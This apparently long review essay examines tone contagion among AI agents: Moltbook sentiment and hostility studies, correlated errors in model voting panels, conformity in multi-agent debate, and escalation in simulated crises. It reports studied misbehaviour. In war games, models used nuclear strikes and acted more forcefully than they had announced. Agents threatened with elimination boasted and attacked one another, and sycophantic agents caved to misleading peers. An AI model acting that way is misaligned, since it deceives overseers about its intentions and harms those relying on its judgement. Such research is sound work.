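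The researchers also tested whether tone carries over from one day to the next. The average sentiment of a day's posts correlated at 0.550 with that of the same day's comments and at 0.540 with that of the next day's comments. Because the next-day correlation was no higher, they found little evidence of delayed spread and suggested that agents react mainly to the current conversation.

These two numbers can't settle the question. If the mood of the site changes slowly, today's posts will resemble tomorrow's, and will therefore predict tomorrow's comments even if agents react only to what they have just read. In that case:

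next-day correlation = 0.550 × correlation between one day's posts and the next day's

The result would be 0.540 if successive days' posts had a correlation of 0.98. If their correlation were much lower, something else, such as delayed influence, would have to link today's posts with tomorrow's comments. A better test would check whether today's posts help predict tomorrow's comments after controlling for tomorrow's posts.

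The site's mood seems to have changed slowly. On a scale from −1 to 1, the sentiment of posts averaged 0.011 across all days and −0.079 on the most negative tenth of days. Three days after those most negative days, the average was still −0.071, less than a tenth of the way back to the overall average. Ben chaabane and colleagues call this partial support for a quick recovery, but warn that the worst day came less than a week before their data end. The pattern looks more like a long negative period, which a change in topics or membership could explain as easily as contagion.

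### Negative posts get more comments

Negative posts received 1.54 comments each on average, compared with 0.43 for neutral posts and 0.38 for positive ones. That is 3.6 times as many as neutral posts. Multiplying these averages by the chance of a negative reply gives the expected number of negative comments per post, another calculation that is not in the paper:

- Negative post: 1.54 × 0.297 = 0.46
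- Neutral post: 0.43 × 0.174 = 0.07
- Positive post: 0.38 × 0.113 = 0.04

By this estimate, a negative post draws about six times as many negative comments as a neutral one, because it gets 3.6 times as many comments and each is 1.7 times as likely to be negative. The calculation assumes that every comment replies to the post, although about 13% reply to other comments. It also assumes that busy threads have the same mix of tones as quiet ones, and that the archive is not missing more comments for one kind of post than for another.

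Negative posts probably attract more comments, though spam may exaggerate the difference. *MoltNet* counted about 600,000 automated token-trading posts by the end of February. If the archive contains all of them, and they were neutral and received no comments, the other neutral posts averaged about 0.58 comments, and the ratio of comments per negative post to comments per neutral post falls from 3.6 to 2.7. But positive posts received even fewer comments than neutral ones, and few of them are likely to be this kind of spam.

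A comment rarely has the same effect as a post. Comments in the archive received only 0.13 replies on average, so a negative comment with the usual number of replies would lead to about 0.04 negative ones. For negativity to sustain itself within a thread, each negative message would have to lead to at least one more. Most threads end because nobody replies, long before anyone needs to calm them down.

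### Hostile posts and comments

*MoltNet* measured open hostility rather than negative sentiment in just over a million posts and 3.2 million comments from the site's first month. Of the comments under hostile posts, 13.7% were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. Later hostility was also more common when the first comment was hostile, at 25.9% compared with 11.1%.

The baseline is three times as high in the comparison of first comments, so the two comparisons probably cover different sets of threads. Agents may continue a discussion more often when it is already quarrelsome. The increases of 10 and 15 percentage points therefore don't measure the same effect, and they are not evidence that a hostile comment is more contagious than a hostile post.

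Most hostile comments received no reply, and the replies they did receive were usually neutral. *MoltNet* describes agents as disengaging from conflict, but they may never have seen the hostile comments. Lack of response was also common across the same data, where 65.6% of posts had no comments and replies to replies were rare. To show that agents avoid hostility, researchers would have to find that hostile comments get fewer replies than other comments in similar threads.

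The subject of a discussion may also affect hostility more than it affects negative sentiment. *"Humans welcome to observe"*, an early study of Moltbook by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found toxic language concentrated in political and economic discussion, according to *The Moltbook Files* (2026). The six themes above have no category for politics, so they can't show how much of the increase in hostile comments is explained by the subject.

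### Upvotes and persona drift

On Moltbook, agents can also influence one another by voting. *MoltNet* measured how similar 9,214 agents' posts were to their persona descriptions before and after each agent's most upvoted post. The average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71% of the agents showed a decline. The decline tended to be larger when the most upvoted post had more upvotes. *MoltNet* concludes that social rewards draw agents away from their personas.

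Other explanations are possible. Agents that were active for at least a week drifted during that week anyway, and their average similarity fell from 0.509 to 0.476. Token-trading posts, which made up 57% of all posts, could also produce an apparent drift because their fixed format resembles almost no agent's persona. An agent that got its best score in January and joined the token trading in February would seem to have lost its persona after being rewarded.

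Agents' posts had little connection with their personas. *MoltNet* paired texts with the personas of randomly chosen agents and set a similarity threshold that only 5% of these pairs exceeded. When posts were paired with their own author's persona, 5.8% exceeded the threshold, barely more than chance. Comments matched their author's persona somewhat more often, with 11.0% above the threshold.

The evidence that upvotes make agents post more is also weak. Among the most popular agents, about 60% of posts came after the best-scoring one, but the share fell to about 35% by the middle of the popularity ranking. If upvotes had no effect, and each of an agent's n posts was equally likely to score best, the average share would be:

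(n − 1) / 2n

That is 33% for an agent with three posts and 45% for one with ten. The popular agents may have responded to upvotes, but agents in the middle of the ranking posted about as much after their best post as would be expected by chance.

Upvotes can affect an agent only if it reads its score or its owner changes its instructions in response. Researchers could test for an effect by excluding the token-trading posts and comparing the drift after a popular post with the drift after a post of the same age that got no upvotes.

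*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found little sign that the influence of votes and replies on agents builds up over time. Ben chaabane and colleagues summarize the paper as evidence that agents interact without durable socialization, stable influence or shared memory. This agrees with the earlier finding that long-active agents did not grow more alike in their wording. Most agents may read too little of what others write, or keep too little of it in their notes, for any influence to last.

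### Comparing the two studies, and agents with people

Ben chaabane and colleagues report that agents neutralize negativity, while *MoltNet* reports that conflict is contagious. Their figures are compatible because, in both studies, replies matched the tone of the earlier message more often than the base rate predicts, but most did not match.

| Earlier message | Same tone afterwards | Same tone after other messages | Ratio |
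|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (Ben chaabane and colleagues) | 29.7% | about 16% | 1.8 |
| Hostile post (*MoltNet*) | 13.7% | 3.6% | 3.8 |
| Hostile first comment (*MoltNet*) | 25.9% | 11.1% | 2.3 |

The 16% is an estimate from the transition table and the share of comments under negative posts. The studies disagree mainly because Ben chaabane and colleagues compare negative replies with neutral ones, while *MoltNet* compares hostile replies with the usual level of hostility. The second comparison is better for measuring contagion, because a rare tone can spread and still be less common than a neutral one.

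Hostility has the higher ratios, perhaps because an attack can provoke its target to respond in kind, whereas a gloomy report about a server does not. But the two studies used different classifiers and samples.

It is harder to say whether tone spreads less between agents than between people. Ben Chaabane and colleagues suggest that it may, but they analysed no human posts and relied on earlier research for the comparison. *MoltNet* used the same language model to label posts from Reddit and Moltbook. Hostile posts were about equally common on the two sites, but hostile comments were much more common on Reddit. People also expressed more anger, while agents expressed more joy and trust.

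This shows that agents wrote fewer hostile comments, but not that hostility was less contagious among them. *MoltNet* does not report how much a hostile post on Reddit raised the hostility of the comments below it. That rise could be smaller than on Moltbook even though Reddit has more hostile comments. Ferrara and Yang's Twitter study doesn't provide that figure for human users either, because it measured the tone of everything users might have read in the previous hour rather than the tone of the message they answered.

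*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* found that, as on human sites, a few agents and posts account for a large share of the activity on Moltbook, and attention to a post fades over time. But agents reciprocate much less often than people do. In Li's data, when one agent commented on another's posts, the other reciprocated in only about 1% of cases, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. *MoltNet* puts the figure for Moltbook at 2.9%. Agents mostly found one another through new posts in their feeds, so an agent that answered an insult angrily would seldom have met the same opponent again.

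## Whether shared tone makes agents err together

Gloom on Moltbook does little harm, since few people rely on what its agents write. It could matter more in a company where nine agents vote on whether a software release is safe, or where one agent checks another's work. Votes and checks help only if the agents make different mistakes. If alarm spreads through the group and impairs every agent's judgement, they may all be wrong at once.

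This worry depends on four claims:

1. Tone spreads between agents.
2. Tone changes the answers that agents give.
3. It changes them in the same direction in every agent.
4. Votes and cross-checks therefore lose value.

Tone does spread in some settings, though in Durupinar's crowds this depended on the backend model. The other claims need evidence of their own.

### How a shared mood could weaken a vote

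Two agents have correlated errors if one is more likely to be wrong on a question when the other is wrong on it too. The correlation ρ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. A standard formula turns the average correlation among n agents into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent agents. Adding more agents would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 2, the reciprocal of the correlation.

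Even a weak correlation can do noticeable damage. Suppose nine agents answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. Now suppose that in a fifth of cases a shared mood lowers every agent's accuracy to 40%, and that they reach 77.5% in the rest. Each agent is still right 70% of the time overall:

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 77.5% = 70%

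But the majority is now right in only 27% of the cases with the mood and 97% of the others, or 83% overall. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the problem, because their individual accuracy is unchanged.

The correlation in this example is only 0.11, but it makes the nine agents' vote equivalent to that of 4.8 independent agents. It weakens a check by a single other agent less, raising the chance that an agent and its checker are both wrong from 9% to 11%.

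The agents' errors are correlated because their shared mood changes over time. If the agents were always alarmed, each would just be less accurate, and an ordinary test would show it.

### Does tone change answers?

An early experiment suggested that rudeness improves accuracy, but a later test by the same researchers found almost no difference. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. The model scored 84.8% when the questions were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite, a gap of two questions. In a similar test for a second paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reported scores of 82.6% for very rude questions and 82.2% for very polite ones.

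The second paper also used 570 exam questions from 57 subjects and added flattery and threats. One threat was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

| Model | Neutral | Flattering | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 78.1% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
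| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 60.5% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points, and flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's by 10, so a warm tone can do as much harm as a hostile one. But the messages were extreme, both models are small and cheap, and the two larger models' scores barely changed.

Milder tones have mostly had small effects. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared polite, neutral and rude versions of 1,446 questions. Rudeness lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout in some humanities subjects, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was largely unaffected. The differences mostly lost statistical significance when the researchers pooled results across subjects.

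*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that no emotion reliably helped or hurt models' performance. When a short emotional sentence was placed before questions from six tests, the scores of three models usually changed little. The fearful sentences, such as "I'm absolutely terrified of making the wrong decision here", come closest to inducing anxiety. In school mathematics, they changed the scores of four models by between −1.3 and +0.1 points. Paraphrasing the question lowered scores more, by up to 8 points, so researchers who rewrite a message in another tone could easily mistake the effect of rewording for the effect of emotion.

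Two other results suggest that models' knowledge is fairly stable. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) reports that adding joyful, encouraging, angry or insecure text changed factual accuracy by about 2% or less. The models that Xu and colleagues made sad scored nearly the same as before on factual questions.

Tone may have more influence on whether a model believes what it reads. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, worded false statements, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 ways. They then asked 16 models questions that the models had answered correctly without the false statements. Emotional appeals ranked as significantly more persuasive than chance, and hedged statements ("might be") as less persuasive. Confident statements ("definitely") did not stand out.

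The ranking doesn't show how large these effects are or whether emotion caused them. An emotional appeal such as "Just accept the goddamn truth" is also a command, and unemotional commands were among the most persuasive wordings. Formal statements and ones phrased as if for a child were also among the most persuasive. Larger models tended to be harder to persuade in two of the three model families.

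Exam questions may also be the wrong test. An alarmed agent might answer them as accurately as a calm one but stop a release on less evidence. It would then raise more false alarms and miss fewer real dangers, and its overall accuracy might not change. Assigned emotions can affect decisions. In *Deal Me Maybe*, angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39% of negotiations and happy ones in 28.91%. But those agents had instructions to be angry or happy, which is a much stronger influence than reading a colleague's angry message.

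### Do all agents shift the same way?

Different models do not always respond to the same tone in the same way. The threats that lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 1.3. In a test of social reasoning, Zhao and colleagues found that the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. A group of agents running on several models would therefore have some protection against shared errors, since some agents might do better under a tone that makes others do worse.

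Copies of one model are the more worrying case, because a tone that lowers the accuracy of one copy should lower the accuracy of all of them. How much this would weaken a vote depends on something that average scores don't reveal. Suppose nine copies of GPT-5-nano read threats half the time, lose the same 11 points when they do, and otherwise make independent errors. There are two extremes:

- If the threats make every question slightly harder, the correlation is only 0.02. The nine copies count as 7.9, and the majority's accuracy is 95.2%, about one point lower than it would be if the copies received threats at different times.
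- If the threats make all the copies fail on the same 11% of questions, which they would otherwise get right, the correlation is about 0.2. The nine copies then count as three or four.

The answer is probably between these two cases. Researchers could find out by publishing which questions each copy got wrong in each tone, not just the averages. If a tone changes accuracy by a point or two, the resulting correlation between the copies' errors would be small even in the worse case.

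### Errors that agents share without any mood

Agents already make many of the same mistakes when they answer the same neutral questions separately. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on errors more often, as did more accurate models, so plausible wrong answers can't fully explain the agreement.

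Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how such overlap affects a vote. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have been expected to produce less than one such case. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model (71.8%) and far below the roughly 94% that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached.

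The "right" answer in that test was the most common answer among 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same problem when judges picked the better of two answers. The table compares three of their panels with Kohli's.

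| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number | Average judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 68% | 72.0% |
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Eleven models of mixed ability | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. As a group, they were still more accurate than the mixed panel. As Hossain and colleagues warn, the effective number therefore doesn't show which panel is best. It is more useful for estimating how much a panel gains by voting. In this table, the mixed panel has the highest effective number and gains 13 points over its average member, while the three leading models gain one point.

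Models' forecasting errors also overlap, though the published figure probably exaggerates how much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), so two models that always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no mistaken beliefs.

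The models in these tests never read one another's messages, and nobody gave them a mood, so the correlations of 0.2 to 0.56 arose without any shared tone. A company that wants its nine agents to make different mistakes should therefore look first at which models they run on. Tone could add to the overlap, but the exam scores above suggest its contribution would usually be much smaller than these correlations.

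### Agents that follow one another

When agents do read one another, they also tend to adopt one another's answers, and this conformity doesn't require any emotion. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five GPT-4o agents answered exam questions separately, then answered the questions they disagreed on again under different conditions. When they reconsidered alone, agents changed 37% of their answers, so an experiment without this comparison would have greatly overstated the group's influence. Of the answers they kept after reconsidering alone, agents switched 29% to a peer's when they saw only which options the others had chosen. Tone can't explain these switches, because the agents saw only the letters of the chosen options.

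Of 960 such conforming changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. When the agents read one another's full reasoning, the majority's accuracy was 77.35%, the same as when they reconsidered alone, but they used 57% more tokens.

The effect of peers depends heavily on whether they are right. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), an agent endorsed false answers to 14.2% of questions about common misconceptions when it had no peers. The rate was 9.0% after it read only correct peers and 32.6% after it read only wrong ones. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one agent read five others, some of which had been told to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply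 when there were three. When all five were misleading, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time.

An agent's response also depends on who is speaking. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, had agents act as auditors estimating a figure in a company's accounts. Someone then told them the estimate was too high or too low, without offering new evidence. The agents revised their estimates for a senior partner, a colleague or a reviewer from another firm, but in most of the twelve model settings they did not for the client's finance chief. An alarmed message may likewise affect agents more when it comes from a teammate than from a customer.

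Sycophancy can make conformity worse. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) reports that sycophantic agents agreed before they had reached the right answer and were less accurate than a single agent. According to *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of one model did better when they corrected their own work alone than when they debated without guidance. Sycophancy is the most likely way for a warm tone to cause shared errors, since agents that praise one another have less reason to object. But neither result shows that warm wording caused the agreement, because a model can give in whether its tone is warm or cold.

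Expressed confidence may spread as well. In the discussions analysed in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents' stated confidence rose by 5.5 points when they ended up right and by 10.5 points, to nearly 90%, when they ended up wrong. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that a model's confidence fell about nine times as much when none of its peers committed to an answer as when six did. Doubt could spread too, although peers who don't commit also provide less information. Either way, a group's confidence is a poor reason to trust its answer.

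### Separating tone from content

None of these experiments shows that a shared tone, apart from the content of the messages, makes agents err together, though some come close. Du and colleagues held the false claim constant while they varied the wording, but they tested one model at a time and did not study votes. Ko and colleagues asked the misleading peers to argue emotionally. This had no additional effect on Qwen2.5 7B, but it lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B by up to 7 points on questions with too little information for a definite answer. But appeals to logic and expertise also reduced accuracy on these questions, and each style came with a different argument.

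*Beyond Preset Identities* (2026) has the same difficulty. Its emotional messages about the environment mention vulnerable residents, which is both a reason and an emotional appeal.

Methods from two other studies could solve this problem. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) changes only a few words in each explanation, such as "might" or "definitely", independently of whether the explanation contains an error. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) keeps a peer's message word for word but labels it as the agent's own earlier opinion. In a choice between two answers, the new label alone shifted even odds to between 68% and 79%, depending on the model. A similar experiment on tone would keep the facts and the label the same and change only the emotion.

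Suppose nine agents each judge whether each of 400 software releases is safe, and the researchers know the right answers. Before each judgement, every agent receives either a flat or an alarmed version of a report from the database agent. Both versions make the same recommendation, and the researchers check them as they would for a replay experiment.

In one condition, all nine agents receive the alarmed version of the same fifth of the releases. In the other, each agent has a separate one-in-five chance of receiving the alarmed version of each release. Each agent reads about as many alarmed reports in both conditions, so its own accuracy should be about the same. Both conditions also use the same releases, so errors that the agents share for other reasons should affect them equally. If the majority does worse when all the agents receive the alarmed version of the same releases, the shared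 tone is responsible.

In the constructed example, the majority would be right 83% of the time when the agents are alarmed together and 90% when they are alarmed separately. Four hundred releases would give the researchers a better than 80% chance of detecting that difference, but they would need several thousand to detect a difference of one percentage point. They should count false alarms and missed dangers separately, and repeat the experiment with nine backend models.

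This design sets each agent's tone directly. To test whether tone that spreads between agents also causes shared errors, the researchers could alarm one agent and let the group talk before voting. In half of the runs, a program would rewrite every message in a flat tone before delivering it, leaving the facts and recommendations unchanged.

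## Whether hostile tone escalates

An argument between agents may die down even if they pick up hostility from one another. It escalates only if the replies keep getting more hostile. In the one experiment that measured this directly, a hostile message made later messages more hostile, but the effect faded within a few turns. Agents in simulated crises often escalate their actions, but the rules and scenario usually explain this better than tone does.

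### Gain per step

One measure of escalation is the gain, which is the hostility of a reply divided by the hostility of the message it answers. Hostility grows if the gain is above 1 on average and decays if it is below 1. Suppose the database agent snaps at the release agent, and a program scores the message 2 out of 10 for hostility. The next four messages would score as follows:

| Gain | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
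|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Both conversations can involve contagion. The quarrel in the second is almost over by turn 5, but the release agent's score of 1.4 is still an effect of the database agent's tone if the release agent would otherwise have written a perfectly friendly reply. The conflict in Moltbook threads looks more like the second conversation, since most comments under hostile posts were not hostile.

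A harsher reply to a single mild message doesn't show escalation. If agents ignore one another and their messages average 3 out of 10 for hostility, a message that happens to score 1 will get replies that are, on average, three times as hostile, and one that scores 9 will get replies a third as hostile. Researchers therefore need to start from hostile messages and follow the conversation for several turns.

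They also need a trustworthy measure of hostility. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million comments that people had posted on news sites and crowd workers had rated. Replies to toxic comments were 2.4 times as likely to be toxic as other replies, but toxicity fell slightly, by 0.12 percentage points, with each further level of reply. When Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the same comments, toxicity appeared to rise by 0.93 points per level. The model often labelled comments toxic because they contained the word "you", which is more common deep in a thread, where people address each other more often. It flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A study that uses a language model to judge hostility could therefore report escalation in a civil conversation.

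Actions can escalate separately from words, as when one agent thanks another warmly and then deletes its database.

### Debates with one rude agent

In *The High Cost of Incivility*, Mangold (2025) had pairs of agents argue for and against 64 controversial proposals. In some debates, one randomly chosen agent was prompted to be rude. The rudeness was mild (sarcasm and smugness), moderate (belittling the other agent), or heavy (open insults). A debate ended when one agent wrote "convinced" or a moderator agent decided that the two agreed.

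The 162 polite debates took 9.4 arguments on average. Debates took 20% longer with a mildly rude agent and 25% longer with a moderately rude one. Mangold left out heavy rudeness because the model refused too often. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) then repeated the experiment on two more models, with about 1,000 debates for each model and level of rudeness. The table includes a slightly larger set of debates from the original model, Llama 3.1.

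| Model | Polite | Mild | Moderate | Heavy | Debates won by the rude agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 9.5 | 11.5 | 11.8 | – | 60–61% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 7.7 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 61–64% |
| Mistral (24B) | 8.3 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 20.1 | 74–75% |

The smallest model was affected most, though the three models differ in much more than size. The agent that opened the debate won 58% to 69% of the time.

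Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold conclude that rudeness is persuasive, but an agent playing a contemptuous character may just be less willing to write "convinced". That would make debates longer and leave the polite agent to concede, whether or not the insults persuaded it. Pairing a polite agent with a courteous but equally stubborn one would distinguish between the two explanations.

These debates also don't show that rudeness made the polite agent ruder. The rude agent was instructed to be rude, and neither study measured its opponent's tone. Mangold's only evidence about that tone is an informal remark that opponents restated their arguments, cleared up misunderstandings and tried to calm things down. If that was typical, opponents returned less hostility than they received, so the gain was below 1.

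### Measuring everyone else's tone

In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) took 200 political posts from Reddit and had GPT-4o mini agents write a chain of four replies to each. They told the first agent to be hostile in one version and constructive in the other, and told the rest to act as ordinary engaged users. The Detoxify classifier scored each message's toxicity from 0 to 1.

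The three later messages had an average toxicity of 0.27 after a hostile first reply and 0.001 after a constructive one. Because the first agent's instructions were the only planned difference, this is strong evidence that its reply influenced the later messages. The effect was fading by the last message, which averaged only 0.14 in the hostile version. When each agent could see only the message it was answering, the average effect was 0.17 and the last message scored 0.02.

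The paper does not include an estimate of the gain, but these figures allow a rough one. If hostility was multiplied by the same factor at each of the three later messages, the gain was about 0.6 when agents could see the whole transcript and 0.2 when they could not. The difference makes sense, because the last agent can still read the original insult in a full transcript.

Some replies were much more hostile than the average. In the full-transcript version, at least one in twenty of the later messages scored 0.93 or more, so an occasional conversation might stay hostile even though most calm down. The hostile agent also had more influence if it kept posting. In a branching discussion, its average effect rose from 0.11 when it posted once to 0.23 when it posted repeatedly.

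Detoxify may exaggerate the effect, because an agent that objects to being called an idiot might receive a high score for repeating the word. Yue and Vance tested seven toxicity classifiers, including Detoxify, at two settings each, and 12 of the 14 combinations overstated how contagious toxicity was in human comments. But that error seems too small to explain a rise from 0.001 to 0.27.

Wang and colleagues also gave agents a running summary of the discussion in place of the transcript. Every summary scored as non-toxic, but replies written from a summary and the latest message were much more toxic in the hostile version. Much of this difference came from the latest message. With the summary alone, the average effect on later messages was only 0.01, although it was 0.10 when measured on the reply after each summary. The researchers had prompted the summarizing model to record the discussion's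 tone, so it is unsurprising that some hostility survived.

### The threat of elimination

Agents can become aggressive without reading a hostile message. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), groups of four or ten agents proposed answers to a shared task over several rounds. In the competitive version, the agents were told in their prompt that only one could win and that the loser "will be removed from the platform". The agents had neutral names and no assigned personalities.

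A language model judged each answer for flattery, inflammatory language, boasting and personal attacks. The table shows the combined score for the four-agent groups, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. In the last column, the groups also had a fair judge, an outside agent that commented on the quality of the answers after each round.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Threat of elimination | Threat and fair judge |
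|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult web searches | Competitive behaviour | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| | Accuracy | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Research proposals | Competitive behaviour | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| | Factuality (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Competitive behaviour | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| | Factuality (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The threat had the largest effect on tasks without a correct answer, where agents have more room to promote themselves. Boasting increased most, followed by inflammatory language and then personal attacks, which means that much of the combined score reflects boasting rather than hostility. The essays also went off topic much more often under the threat.

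Every agent read the same threat, which could have made them all aggressive without any contagion. When the agents voted on whose answer was worst, their explanations became more aggressive and more openly ambitious as the rounds went on and rivals were eliminated. But the danger of elimination was also becoming more obvious, so this change need not have come from the other agents' tone. Threatening only one agent and measuring the tone of the others would help to separate the effect of the threat from contagion.

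### Simulated crises

Escalation of actions is easiest to see in war games. In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight agents governed fictional nations for 14 simulated days. The agents chose among 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack (Elbaum and Panter, 2025, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*). All five models escalated, even from a neutral starting point, and sometimes suddenly. Those models are now old, but newer ones also escalate.

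In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced their intentions and separately chose their actions. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give way. No model chose any of the eight available concessions.

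GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully isolate the deadlines' effect, but a model facing certain defeat at a fixed time has an incentive to gamble.

The models often worded their decisions calmly. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes on the last turn and called it "controlled". The models' actual moves matched their announced ones about 70% of the time. Once a crisis had become nuclear, Claude usually acted more forcefully than it had announced. A program that scored only the language of these exchanges would have missed much of the escalation.

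A simpler game gives clearer evidence about tone. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), agents chose each round whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended at the first attack. An agent did best by attacking a peaceful opponent and worst by being attacked while peaceful. Four models played 80 games in each version:

| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
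| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents, known to last ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 42.5% |

In the basic game, almost every attack came in the first round, before the agents had read anything from each other, so another agent's hostile tone can't have caused those attacks. The rise with three agents also doesn't show that each agent became more aggressive. If agents attacked independently and as often as in the basic game, adding a third would raise the share to about 79%.

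Most of the improvement in the version with messages must have come from agents knowing that they could communicate, rather than from anything the other agent wrote. Nearly all the attacks in that version also came in the first round, and agents could read each other's messages only from the second round on. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar game between nations. Its prompt limits messages to eight or nine words, which leaves little room for tone, and makes points the only measure of success.

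The scenario also has a large effect when there is no opposing agent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 76 crises. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences that presented the crisis as a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was significant in only three models. These sentences also raised the stakes, so the increase can't be attributed to alarming language alone. The models gave the same answer in all five attempts for only 43% of the crisis prompts.

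Incentives and scenarios therefore explain much more of the escalation in these games than tone does. None of the games varied an opponent's tone while keeping its actions the same, so tone may still have had some effect. Payne's game would be a good place to test this, by having the opponent announce the same move either coldly or furiously.

### Does training keep agents civil?

Several results suggest that post-training makes agents less hostile. In Rivera and colleagues' war game, the model that escalated most was the only one without training on human feedback, although this is only one model. The Llama model in Mangold's debates mostly refused to write heavy insults. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), comments in a simulated forum were less toxic than those on Voat, the Reddit-like site it imitated. Comments on Voat were about six times as toxic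 as the posts that started the threads, compared with 1.4 times in the simulation. The simulation's ratio was lower partly because its opening posts were far more toxic than Voat's.

But prompting can remove much of this restraint. Agents in that forum wrote more toxic messages when the researchers assigned them a toxic disposition, and the "trolls" in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (2025) were consistently toxic. Examples can have the same effect as instructions. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), agents that imitated social media users were seldom toxic by default, but toxicity appeared when their prompts included those users' past comments.

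Training also seems to restrain insults better than forceful actions. Payne's three models still used nuclear weapons in most games despite post-training, perhaps because they treated the games as fiction or as contests to win. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) reports that models in repeated games rarely betray a partner first but usually retaliate. Retaliation in kind has a gain of 1, so a single mistaken attack could start a feud that continues indefinitely at the same intensity.

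It is less certain that a hostile majority overcomes training. Repeated hostile posts had a larger effect in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and seven saddened agents strongly affected a neutral one in an earlier study. But none of the experiments covered here placed one neutral agent among several hostile ones.

### Reducing hostility

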